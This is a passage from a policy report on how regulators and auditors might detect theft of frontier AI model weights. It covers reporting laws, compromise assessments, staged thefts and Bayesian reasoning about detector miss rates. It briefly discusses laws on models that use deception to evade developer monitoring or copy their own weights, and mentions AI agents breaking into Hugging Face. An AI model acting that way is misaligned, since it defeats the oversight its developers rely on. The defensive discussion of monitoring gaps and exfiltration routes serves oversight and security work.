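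A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it covers only critical safety incidents, so after a theft of weights it could start only once someone had died or been injured. A developer that knew someone had stolen a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon would not have to report the theft under either deadline.

The law is stricter about models that deceive their developers. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So a developer might have to report a model that used deception to copy its own weights, but not a spy who copied them.

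The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 listed theft of weights itself as a reportable incident. An amendment in March 2026 aligned the definition with California's, so a theft counts only if someone dies or is injured. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that developers will have 72 hours to report once they determine, or have enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which might allow it to cover thefts that injure no one.

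The European Union has a broader rule in its Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The rule applies even if nobody is hurt, and a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to trigger it. The glossary counts unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as exfiltration. After the first report, the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

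A developer's lawyers might still argue that the EU rule doesn't apply. The Code gives precedence to definitions in the AI Act, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property. But Measure 9.3 names exfiltration, so a signatory that relied on this argument would be taking a risk.

### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose all three sets of rules apply to a developer, and in 2027 a state's hackers copy the developer's leading model and use the copy in private. The developer notices nothing for ten weeks, until its engineers find that someone read 2 terabytes from storage without approval. Six weeks later, investigators confirm the theft.

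| Date | What happens | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Hackers copy the weights | No duty | No duty | No duty, because the developer is unaware |
| May 10 | Engineers find the unexplained reads | No duty | No duty | Report by May 15 if theft seems reasonably likely |
| June 21 | Investigators confirm the theft | No duty | No duty | Report by June 26 at the latest |

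In California and New York, the developer has no duty to report the theft because it knows of no injury. If the government that stole the model later used it in a cyberattack on a hospital and a patient died, the theft could become reportable. But the developer would have to discover that the attackers had used its model, which is unlikely if they ran it on their own computers.

The EU duty may not start if the developer doesn't look hard enough. On May 10, engineers could decide that the storage meter was probably wrong and close the case without suspecting a theft. If the developer had already deleted the logs needed to explain the reads, investigators might never confirm anything. Because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of an incident, the Code requires signatories to keep track of it in advance.

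SB 53 could still help indirectly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights and follow what they publish. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If the developer in the example announced in July that its weights were safe, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, though it could avoid that penalty by saying nothing.

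From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it reviewed, without naming the developers. If the summary lists no thefts of weights, a regulator can conclude only that nobody reported a theft that led to an injury. The absence of a report under the EU Code is somewhat better evidence that no theft occurred, because a signatory that follows the rules would have reported any theft it suspected. But it is no evidence about thefts that the developer missed.

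### Federal bills and securities rules

Congress considered several bills in 2026 that would change this, but none appears to have become law by early December. Two House bills would have covered the theft in the example.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require developers to report a theft within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred. They would also have to report attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and serious incidents that were avoided only by luck. These rules would apply to models that the Commerce Department designates as potentially dangerous.

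The same bill would prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments from using the information to regulate that developer. Governments could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. This would remove one reason to hide a theft. But if a report revealed that the developer had left a copy of the weights unencrypted, a regulator who wanted to penalise that would need evidence from another source, such as an audit.

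The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to weights, require no harm. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23.

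The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring AI developers to report incidents or undergo audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. For silent leaks, the federal rule would be stronger than those in California and New York, though state officials often object when Congress overrides their laws. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports.

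Other federal efforts are less specific about stolen weights. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is meant to improve how the government tracks AI security incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call, but reviewing what a model can do doesn't reveal who else has a copy.

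Regulators may learn more from disclosures required by securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires companies whose shares trade on US exchanges to report material cyber incidents within four business days. Tech Jack Solutions compares this deadline with the 72-hour limit in Illinois's AI bill. The SEC rule applies to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and should have applied to Anthropic since its listing in November 2026.

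The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has to make that decision without unreasonable delay. In the example, a listed developer that confirmed the theft on Monday, June 21 and judged it material on Wednesday would have to file a report by the following Tuesday, June 29. This report would be public, unlike a report to a state agency, so there would then be a public sign of the theft.

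A company could reasonably argue that the theft of an old model isn't material, and one as large as Alphabet might argue the same about a newer model. The US attorney general can also delay disclosure for national security or public safety reasons, which might well apply if a foreign state had stolen a leading model. Investors who see no filing therefore can't conclude that no theft has occurred.

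### Auditing the rules or searching for an intruder

Reporting duties depend on what the developer already knows. An outside auditor can look for more, but what they find depends on the type of audit. An audit of written controls checks whether the developer has adequate security rules and follows them, whereas a compromise assessment looks for signs of an intrusion.

So far, lawmakers have mostly required audits of written controls. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains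 that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit every year.

Such an audit can easily miss a theft. Suppose a developer's rules require two people to approve every load of the weights, and its servers load them 400 times a day, or 146,000 times a year. An auditor checks 60 randomly chosen loads and finds two approvals for each. If a thief made three of the year's loads, the chance that the sample included any of them was about 0.12%. The auditor could correctly conclude that staff normally follow the rule, but not that nobody stole the weights.

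| | Audit of written controls | Compromise assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether the developer follows its security rules | Find out whether an intruder has been in its systems |
| Main evidence | Policies, approvals and samples of records | Full logs, contents of disks and memory, network records |
| Example of a finding | Two people approved all 60 loads in the sample | An unknown program read the weights on March 1 |
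| Thefts it can miss | Those outside the sample or within the rules | Those that left no surviving trace |

An audit of written controls is still worth having because it can establish what evidence should exist. If the auditor confirms that the developer keeps its access logs for two years and records every key release, a later search of those logs will be much more useful. If the auditor instead finds that the developer deletes the logs after 90 days, a regulator can order it to stop before more evidence is lost.

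### How a compromise assessment works

The assessor first agrees with the developer on the scope, which should include every machine that has held the weights since the first checkpoint. It should also include the systems that could give someone access to those machines, such as the key service, the login system, backup servers and network equipment. Network equipment should stay in scope even when time is short, because the BRICKSTORM hackers hid there. In the final report, the assessor lists anything that was out of scope, because the findings won't apply to it.

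Next, the assessor makes an independent copy of the logs. If the developer's staff choose which records to hand over, an insider could leave out important ones. The assessor should collect the logs directly from the systems that store them and calculate a hash of each file, so that nobody can later alter the copy unnoticed. Some intruders' programs exist only in a computer's memory, so the assessor also needs to copy the memory of selected machines before anyone restarts them. The assessor can then check whether the logs are complete by comparing them with records outside the developer's control, such as a cloud company's traffic figures.

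The search begins with lists, published by security companies and government agencies, of files, internet addresses and account names that hackers used in earlier attacks. Software can quickly compare the developer's records with these lists. A match is strong evidence of an intrusion, but the lists don't help against a state that uses new tools for an important target.

To find unknown traces, the assessor looks for things that should not be there if nobody has broken in. Suppose 10,000 inference servers should run identical software, but three of them also run an extra program. The program may be a harmless test that an engineer forgot to remove, but it is unusual enough to investigate. The assessor can also start from a possible method of theft. If a thief had copied the weights through the backup account, for example, that account should have made a large read outside the backup schedule.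 This work takes much longer than comparing lists and depends heavily on how well the assessor understands the developer's normal operations.

Interviews help explain what the search has found. An engineer may be able to identify the program on the three servers in a few minutes. Interviews can also uncover problems that were never logged, such as a missing drive or a colleague who asked for unusual access. It makes sense to interview people separately and to copy the evidence before questioning anyone whose user account looks suspicious. Otherwise, an insider might coordinate a story with colleagues or delete records.

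The assessor then grades each finding by how strong the evidence is. A single verdict of "breached" or "not breached" would hide the difference between a search that found nothing and one that had nothing to search. For the theft in the earlier example, the findings might look like this:

| Grade | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Someone read the weights without approval on March 1 | The storage meter and the server's log agree |
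| Probable | A complete copy left the data centre | Outgoing traffic rose by a similar amount over the next month |
| Unexplained | An administrator's account was active at 3 a.m. | The administrator doesn't remember logging in |
| Impossible to assess | How the intruder first got in | The developer deleted the login records from January |

An assessor needs very broad access, including permission to copy logs and memory from any machine in scope. The assessor doesn't usually need the weights or their decryption keys, because file names, sizes, hashes and access times are enough to trace copies. Access to suppliers is harder to arrange. If a cloud company runs the servers, the most useful records may belong to that company, and the developer can't hand them over unless its contract gives it the right to them.

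The FRONTIER Act would give auditors timely access to any records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to review material on its premises. A strict ban on copying would make it hard to secure the evidence. As a compromise, auditors could keep the copied logs on a locked computer in the developer's building and take away only their hashes.

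The bill would add continuing assessments of the largest developers by licensed organisations, which would have to report at least every six months. The assessors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any important limits on their access. This is better for a regulator than the bill's annual audit, where the developer receives the report first and passes on a redacted copy.

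### Who has checked developers' security

The security appendix of the EU Code is the most detailed set of official requirements for protecting weights. Signatories must keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They must also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, review who has access at least every six months, and run background checks on people who could access the weights. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

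The appendix also includes measures that could detect a theft. Signatories must install intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, have a security team respond to the alerts, and arrange frequent tests by people who try to break in. But the appendix does not specifically require a compromise assessment or set a minimum period for keeping access logs. It calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which largely leaves the decision to the developer.

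Each signatory also chooses which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, and hackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes these hackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. The signatory must also include any other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't specifically name states. A signatory could therefore meet its own goal and still be vulnerable to states, the thieves most likely to keep a stolen model private.

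Little is publicly known about who has audited frontier developers' security. RAND has assessed OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic says RAND had no access to the company's internal systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and independent firms published reports about the attack. They were investigating a known incident, which is easier than searching for one nobody has noticed. No frontier developer appears to have published an outside compromise assessment of the systems that hold its weights.

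The EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, may know more. For each new model, signatories must give the office a report that describes their security and includes any available outside security reviews. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to, while the public gets a summary at most. A regulator elsewhere could ask a developer for the same documents.

### Warnings from intelligence agencies

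An intelligence agency with access to a foreign government's computers or communications might learn of a theft by finding the stolen files or hearing officials discuss them, even if the developer's logs contain no evidence of it. This is one of the few ways to detect a copy that a state runs entirely in private.

Agencies have good reasons to keep such discoveries to themselves, because a warning can reveal how they got the information. A developer may therefore receive only a vague message that a foreign group has shown interest in its systems. If the warning includes a date, an internet address or the name of a compromised account, an assessor can search a few days of logs thoroughly instead of two years superficially.

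The NSA, CISA and FBI did not allege any weight theft in their advisory on distillation. This is only weak evidence that they knew of none, since they might well have kept it secret. A regulator with the necessary security clearance would learn more by asking the agencies directly than by relying on what they publish.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a theft that the developer has discovered but not disclosed. For example, OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 intrusion long before the public did, and many of them could have alerted a regulator. Whistleblowers are much less useful when the developer doesn't know about a theft, although they might still report poor monitoring, such as security alerts that nobody reads.

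SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, provided they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For these protections, the law defines such incidents more widely, to include thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property. The wider definition affects which employees qualify for protection, but not what they can disclose.

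To qualify for whistleblower protection, an employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. Concealing a theft that injured nobody isn't a violation in itself. The employee could argue that the stolen model is dangerous, which would be easier if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that the developer broke its own published security rules or misled the public about them. Uncertainty about whether these arguments would succeed might discourage employees from risking their careers to report a theft.

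Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation. Illinois has similar protections, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Anonymity may be hard to maintain if only five people know about a theft. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's security chapter thought Europe's legal protections were limited and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act left out whistleblower protections from an earlier draft.

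### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can come months after a theft, when some of the evidence may be gone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that includes evaluators who work inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by stationing its own inspectors at nuclear power plants.

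In the earlier example, a resident evaluator could have learned about the 2 terabytes of unexplained reads on May 10 and asked to see the investigation. If engineers had blamed a faulty meter, the evaluator could have asked them to test it. The evaluator could also have stopped the developer from deleting the relevant logs. Without someone on site, a regulator would have depended on the developer's own judgement about whether a theft was likely.

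Evaluators could help detect theft only if they could see security alarms and access logs. People hired to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks may have neither, and may not know how to investigate an intrusion. Evaluators who spend years at one company can also become too friendly with its staff, so it would be sensible to rotate them and have them report to someone outside the company.

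### Objections to reports and audits

Developers worry that reports will expose their weaknesses to other attackers or their secrets to competitors. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. It also requires the state to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. Reports under the SEC's rule are public, but a company can describe the effect of a theft without explaining how the thief got in.

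A government agency that collects detailed reports also becomes a target, a realistic concern after the theft of the State Department's emails. The risk depends largely on what the reports contain. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither a spy nor a regulator would learn much from that. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report the suspected thief, the method and the security flaw, if they knew them. A developer could first send a short notice, then show officials the technical details on its own premises so they would not need to take a copy away.

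Auditors create another risk, because anyone with access to all of a developer's logs and servers could help a thief or become one. An auditor who works for several developers would be an especially attractive target. Developers can limit the risk by providing the computers auditors use, letting them read but not change data, logging what they do and closing their accounts afterwards. If developers also withhold the decryption keys, a thief who steals an auditor's password can't use it to decrypt the weights. Some risk remains, but most developers already give some administrators and suppliers more access than this.

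Cost is a weaker objection for the companies concerned. If ten specialists each charged $3,000 a day for 60 working days, a compromise assessment would cost $1.8 million. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $333 million a year. For the smallest of these developers, the assessment would cost around half a percent of annual AI spending. The demand on the developer's own security staff may be a bigger problem than the fee, since they would have to answer the assessor's questions while still defending the company.

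Some people also doubt that auditors will be independent if developers pay them. The FRONTIER Act would forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. But a developer could still choose its auditor and replace one it found too thorough. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and having the developer pay.

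A more difficult objection is that a duty to report known thefts can discourage developers from looking for them. A company that searches its systems thoroughly may find a theft and have to disclose it, while a less careful competitor finds nothing and looks safer. The EU Code tries to encourage honest reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would restrict how governments could use one. These provisions make it safer to report a theft but don't require anyone to look for it. To make developers look, a regulator would have to require regular compromise assessments and minimum periods for keeping logs, whether or not the developer suspects anything.

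AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more cautious about such detailed requirements, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular detection tool into law, but it applies less to log retention. A rule requiring developers to keep access logs for two years would not become outdated when they changed their models or security software.

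## Testing the detectors and judging a clean result

After a break-in, companies often announce that they have found "no evidence" of anything worse. OpenAI did this in May 2026, after malicious code in a shared software library infected two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the intruders took some credentials from its internal code, but the company found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, which would include model weights. OpenAI had made a similar statement a month earlier about another infected library, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). The Next Web reported that when outsiders got access to Mythos Preview that April, Anthropic said there was no evidence that the access had gone beyond a vendor's systems.

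In a Q&A in its May announcement, OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether anyone had compromised its products or user data, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. That lack of evidence justifies the "No" only if OpenAI would probably have found evidence of a real compromise. Abhishek Sharma, founder of Move78 International, wrote that OpenAI's statement matters but "has a boundary".

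The value of a company's statement that it found no theft depends on how often its detectors miss one. If one company's detectors would notice nine thefts in ten and another's would notice one in ten, both companies can truthfully report that they found nothing, but only the first report is reassuring. It also helps to know who searched and where. Grafana Labs, which the same attack hit in May, let Mandiant search its logs, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that users receive. But even a good description of a search doesn't show how often it would miss a theft.

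### Staging thefts to measure the miss rate

An auditor can estimate the miss rate by staging thefts. The auditor and one or two senior people at the developer first agree on the dates, the routes and what counts as detection. An alarm that nobody reads should count as a miss, and so should an investigation that begins after the last file has left.

Engineers then fill dummy files with random numbers, give them the size and format of real weights, and store them behind the same controls. Without warning the security staff, an authorised team tries to move the files to a computer outside the company. The team records the time of every step so investigators can distinguish its activity from a real intruder's. The auditor records how many of the thefts the staff notice, how long they take to notice each one, and which detector raised the alarm.

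A perfect score does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n staged thefts is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 thefts out of 10, this gives 26%. For 30 out of 30, it gives 9.5%. The same reasoning works when the staff miss some of the thefts, and the limit rises quickly:

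| Staged thefts | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Statisticians call this limit the Clopper–Pearson bound. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use it in their running test on model replies to calculate an upper limit on how often honest servers produce suspicious replies.

Realistic tests take a long time. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, moving a 3.6-terabyte dummy takes 36 days, so 30 such tests in a row would take almost three years. Lifting the cap would speed them up, but the staff would see a surge in traffic that a real thief could not produce. It makes more sense for an auditor to test some detectors separately, for example by running thousands of altered replies through a replay check on a test server, and to save the full-size mock thefts to find out whether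 people respond to the alarms.

The auditor also has to report the results separately for each route. Suppose the staff catch all 10 thefts over the network and all 10 by an insider with a drive, but none of the 10 that hide data in model replies. The average miss rate is 33%, but a thief who knows about the weakness will use that last route and almost always succeed.

### What published exercises have found

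No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a staged theft of its weights. The closest published test took place at the US Department of the Interior, where the internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), tried to steal data from one of the department's cloud systems. The OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes more than 100 attempts over a week to send out fictitious personal records. The testers used well-known techniques and an ordinary account, and watched the department's security logs for a reaction. Nobody reacted, even to a final attempt that sent out a gigabyte and was designed to be noticed.

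The attempts were not really independent, since they all tested the same software on one system within a week. If they had been, 100 misses out of 100 would put the miss rate at 97% or more. The misses are strong evidence that this software could not detect these techniques, but they don't show how often the department would miss other kinds of theft. The software might have noticed terabytes of weights, but a thief who hid 600 megabytes a day in model replies, as in the calculation by Brown and colleagues, would send out less in a day than the testers did in that last attempt.

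In an earlier test, the Interior Department's OIG attacked the department's public-facing systems, and the department detected the attacks and responded as agreed. Nextgov's headline for the result, *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022), sounds much broader than the test was. A regulator who read only the headline might have expected the department to notice stolen records too.

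In a broader exercise in 2022, a CISA team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure organisation that CISA (2023) described as having a "mature cyber posture". The team went undetected, then tried to provoke a response with 13 conspicuous actions. Ten of them drew no reaction, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a machine, antivirus software deleted a file, and four employees reported what looked like ransomware.

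CISA says it also runs long, unannounced exercises in which its team imitates a state's hackers and measures how long they could stay in a network. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reported that in one exercise, which began in early 2023, the team remained in a federal agency's network for five months before telling the agency's security staff.

How well an organisation responds can matter more than the attack. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes similar attacks by a CISA red team on two organisations. One isolated the affected machines within minutes. The other received alerts about the intrusion among thousands of false ones, and its staff marked some of the real alerts as false because they couldn't find out who owned the affected system. The team read the security staff's email to check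 whether anyone had noticed. It eventually gained full control of both networks, including that of the organisation that had responded quickly.

Picus, a company that simulates attacks on its customers' systems, has much more data. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, on average, 58% of 338 million simulated attacks in the first half of 2026 left a log entry and 14% triggered a useful alert. So about 44 in every 100 attacks would have left a record without alerting anyone. A later search of the logs might find those, but not the 42 that left no record. SecurityBrief US adds that customers' systems blocked only 7% of attempts to send out data, which is a measure of prevention rather than detection. Picus sells this kind of testing, and its customers may not resemble an AI developer.

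### Why staged thefts may flatter the detectors

Testers need permission and have to avoid causing damage. They usually leave the logs intact because the company needs them, but a real intruder may delete or alter entries. Testers may also rely on known techniques, while a state can save a new technique for an important target.

A dummy file can also make a simulated theft easier to notice than a real one. Inference servers read the real weights all day, so a thief's read may look normal, but any read of a dummy is unusual. The developer can reduce this difference by having its own servers load the dummy regularly. Tests also tend to be faster than real thefts, since few companies would pay a team to move files slowly for a year.

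Some features of a test make detection harder than it would be in a real theft. A team that starts inside the network skips the break-in, when staff might have caught a real thief. The Interior Department's watchdog tested a copy of the system, although the copy had the same data and security controls as the original.

On balance, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because staff who miss a team using well-known techniques would probably miss a state too, whereas a state might still get past staff who catch the team. The 26% and 9.5% limits allow for chance in a small number of tests, but not for differences between the testers and real thieves.

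### How much silence should reassure a regulator

To interpret a result of no alarm, a regulator also needs a prior, the probability of theft before considering the detector's result. Suppose the prior is 10% for a given year. Out of 1,000 such years, 100 would include a theft. A detector with a 17% chance of catching a theft, the figure from the text-only calculation by Brown and colleagues, would miss 83 of them. If it never raises false alarms, 983 years would pass without an alarm (those 83 plus the 900 without a theft), and 8.4% of them would include a theft.

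With a prior p and a detection chance d, Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

A better detector makes a large difference:

| Chance of detecting a theft | Missed thefts in 1,000 years | Chance of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 83 | 8.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 74% | 26 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

The 74% row is a cautious estimate for a detector that caught all 10 staged thefts, since its miss rate could be as high as 26%. Twenty more successful tests would lower the figure from 2.8% to about 1%, without any change to the detector.

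False alarms hardly affect these results. If the detector raised one in 1% of the years without a theft, the 8.4% would become 8.5%.

### How much to believe an alarm

False alarms matter much more when the detector does go off. Suppose it catches half of all thefts and has a 1% false-alarm rate. With a 10% prior, 1,000 years would include 50 alarms from thefts and 9 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 85% of the time. With a 1% prior, there would be 5 alarms from thefts and about 10 false ones, and an alarm would be right only about 34% of the time. If f is the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

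$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The prior and the false-alarm rate have to cover the same period. A regulator can't combine a yearly prior with a daily false-alarm rate, because false alarms add up over the year. The 1% false-alarm limit in the running test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues already covers the whole time the test runs.

A 34% chance of theft is too low for an accusation, but more than enough to justify saving the logs and starting an investigation. Investigating a false alarm would waste some staff time, but a day's delay in responding to a real theft could give the thief time to finish copying the model.

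### Where the prior could come from

None of the available sources gives a good prior probability of theft. Counts of known leaks and figures on espionage in other industries both leave out the thefts that stayed secret, which are the ones that matter here.

The regulator could also ask experts to consider how well the developer protects its weights, which states want them and what else those states could attack with the same effort. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about what states can do. A secret warning from an intelligence agency might be better evidence than any of this, but few regulators would see one.

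A prior of 10% is therefore an educated guess, and a sensible person could argue for 1% or 30%. A regulator should try several values and see whether the decision changes. For a detector with a 50% detection chance and a 1% false-alarm rate, the results are:

| Prior | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 96% |

An alarm justifies an investigation in every row. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the chance of theft is still between 0.5% and 18%, depending almost entirely on the initial guess.

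An auditor can avoid choosing a prior by reporting how much a result changes the odds of theft. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 50, the detection chance divided by the false-alarm rate, and silence roughly halves them. A regulator who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 50 to 9 after an alarm, which is the 85% in the table. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on the factor of 50 if someone has measured both rates.

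### Why several detectors may be no better than one

A developer's argument that a thief would have to get past several detectors is weaker if those detectors tend to miss the same thefts. If three detectors each miss half of all thefts and their misses are independent, all three miss a theft only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). But if all three read the same access log and miss a theft whenever the thief has altered that log, they miss the same thefts, and together they still miss half.

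Most real cases are probably in between. Suppose thieves control the log in 30% of thefts, and all three detectors miss those thefts. In the other 70%, each detector independently misses about 29% of thefts, so each still misses half overall. All three then miss nearly 32% of thefts, about two and a half times the rate you would get by multiplying their individual miss rates. With a 10% prior, the chance of theft when none of the three raises an alert is 3.4%, compared with 1.4% if they were independent.

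Detectors can share weak points other than the log. Three detectors may send their alarms to the same overworked team, or run on machines that the same administrator controls. A very skilled thief may also be good at avoiding all of them. OpenAI called for overlapping, independent controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Staged thefts can reveal this kind of dependence if the auditor records which thefts each detector missed. If three independent detectors each miss half of 40 staged thefts, about 5 thefts should get past all three. If 18 get past all three, the auditor should treat the detectors as little better than one. The developer could then move one of them to separate equipment, such as a meter on the outgoing cable that doesn't use the access log.

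Alarms can depend on each other too. If two independent detectors with the same rates as before both go off, the odds of theft rise by a factor of 2,500, raising a 1% prior to 96%. If both read the same faulty log, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 34%. An investigator should find out where each alarm got its data before counting them as separate evidence.

### What to do with each finding

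Nobody has published the miss rates and false-alarm rates that a regulator would need to work out these probabilities for a real developer. Without them, a regulator can still ask what each finding supports, what else could have caused it, and how to tell the explanations apart:

| Finding | What it supports | Other explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean access log | Every recorded use of the weights has an explanation | There was no theft, or the thief avoided or altered the log, or the entries are no longer there | Compare the log with independent meters and stage a theft to test it |
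| Tripped canary | Someone or something used a decoy | A backup program, a curious engineer, or an AI agent doing its normal work | Save the logs and search all other activity by the same account and machine |
| Failed replay | A server sent a reply that the logged model and seed would probably not have produced | Rounding errors, a bug, an unrecorded software update or a faulty log | Repeat the replay on a second trusted computer and see whether the mismatches come from one server or a few accounts |
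| Matching watermark | The suspect model comes from a marked copy of the weights | A customer or partner had permission to use it, or the developer chose the pattern after seeing the suspect's weights | Check the pattern against the hash that the auditor received earlier, then search the access records for that copy |
| Agency warning | An intelligence agency believes that someone targeted or took the weights | The attempt failed, the information is wrong, or it concerns distillation | Ask for a date, an internet address or an account name, and search the matching logs thoroughly |
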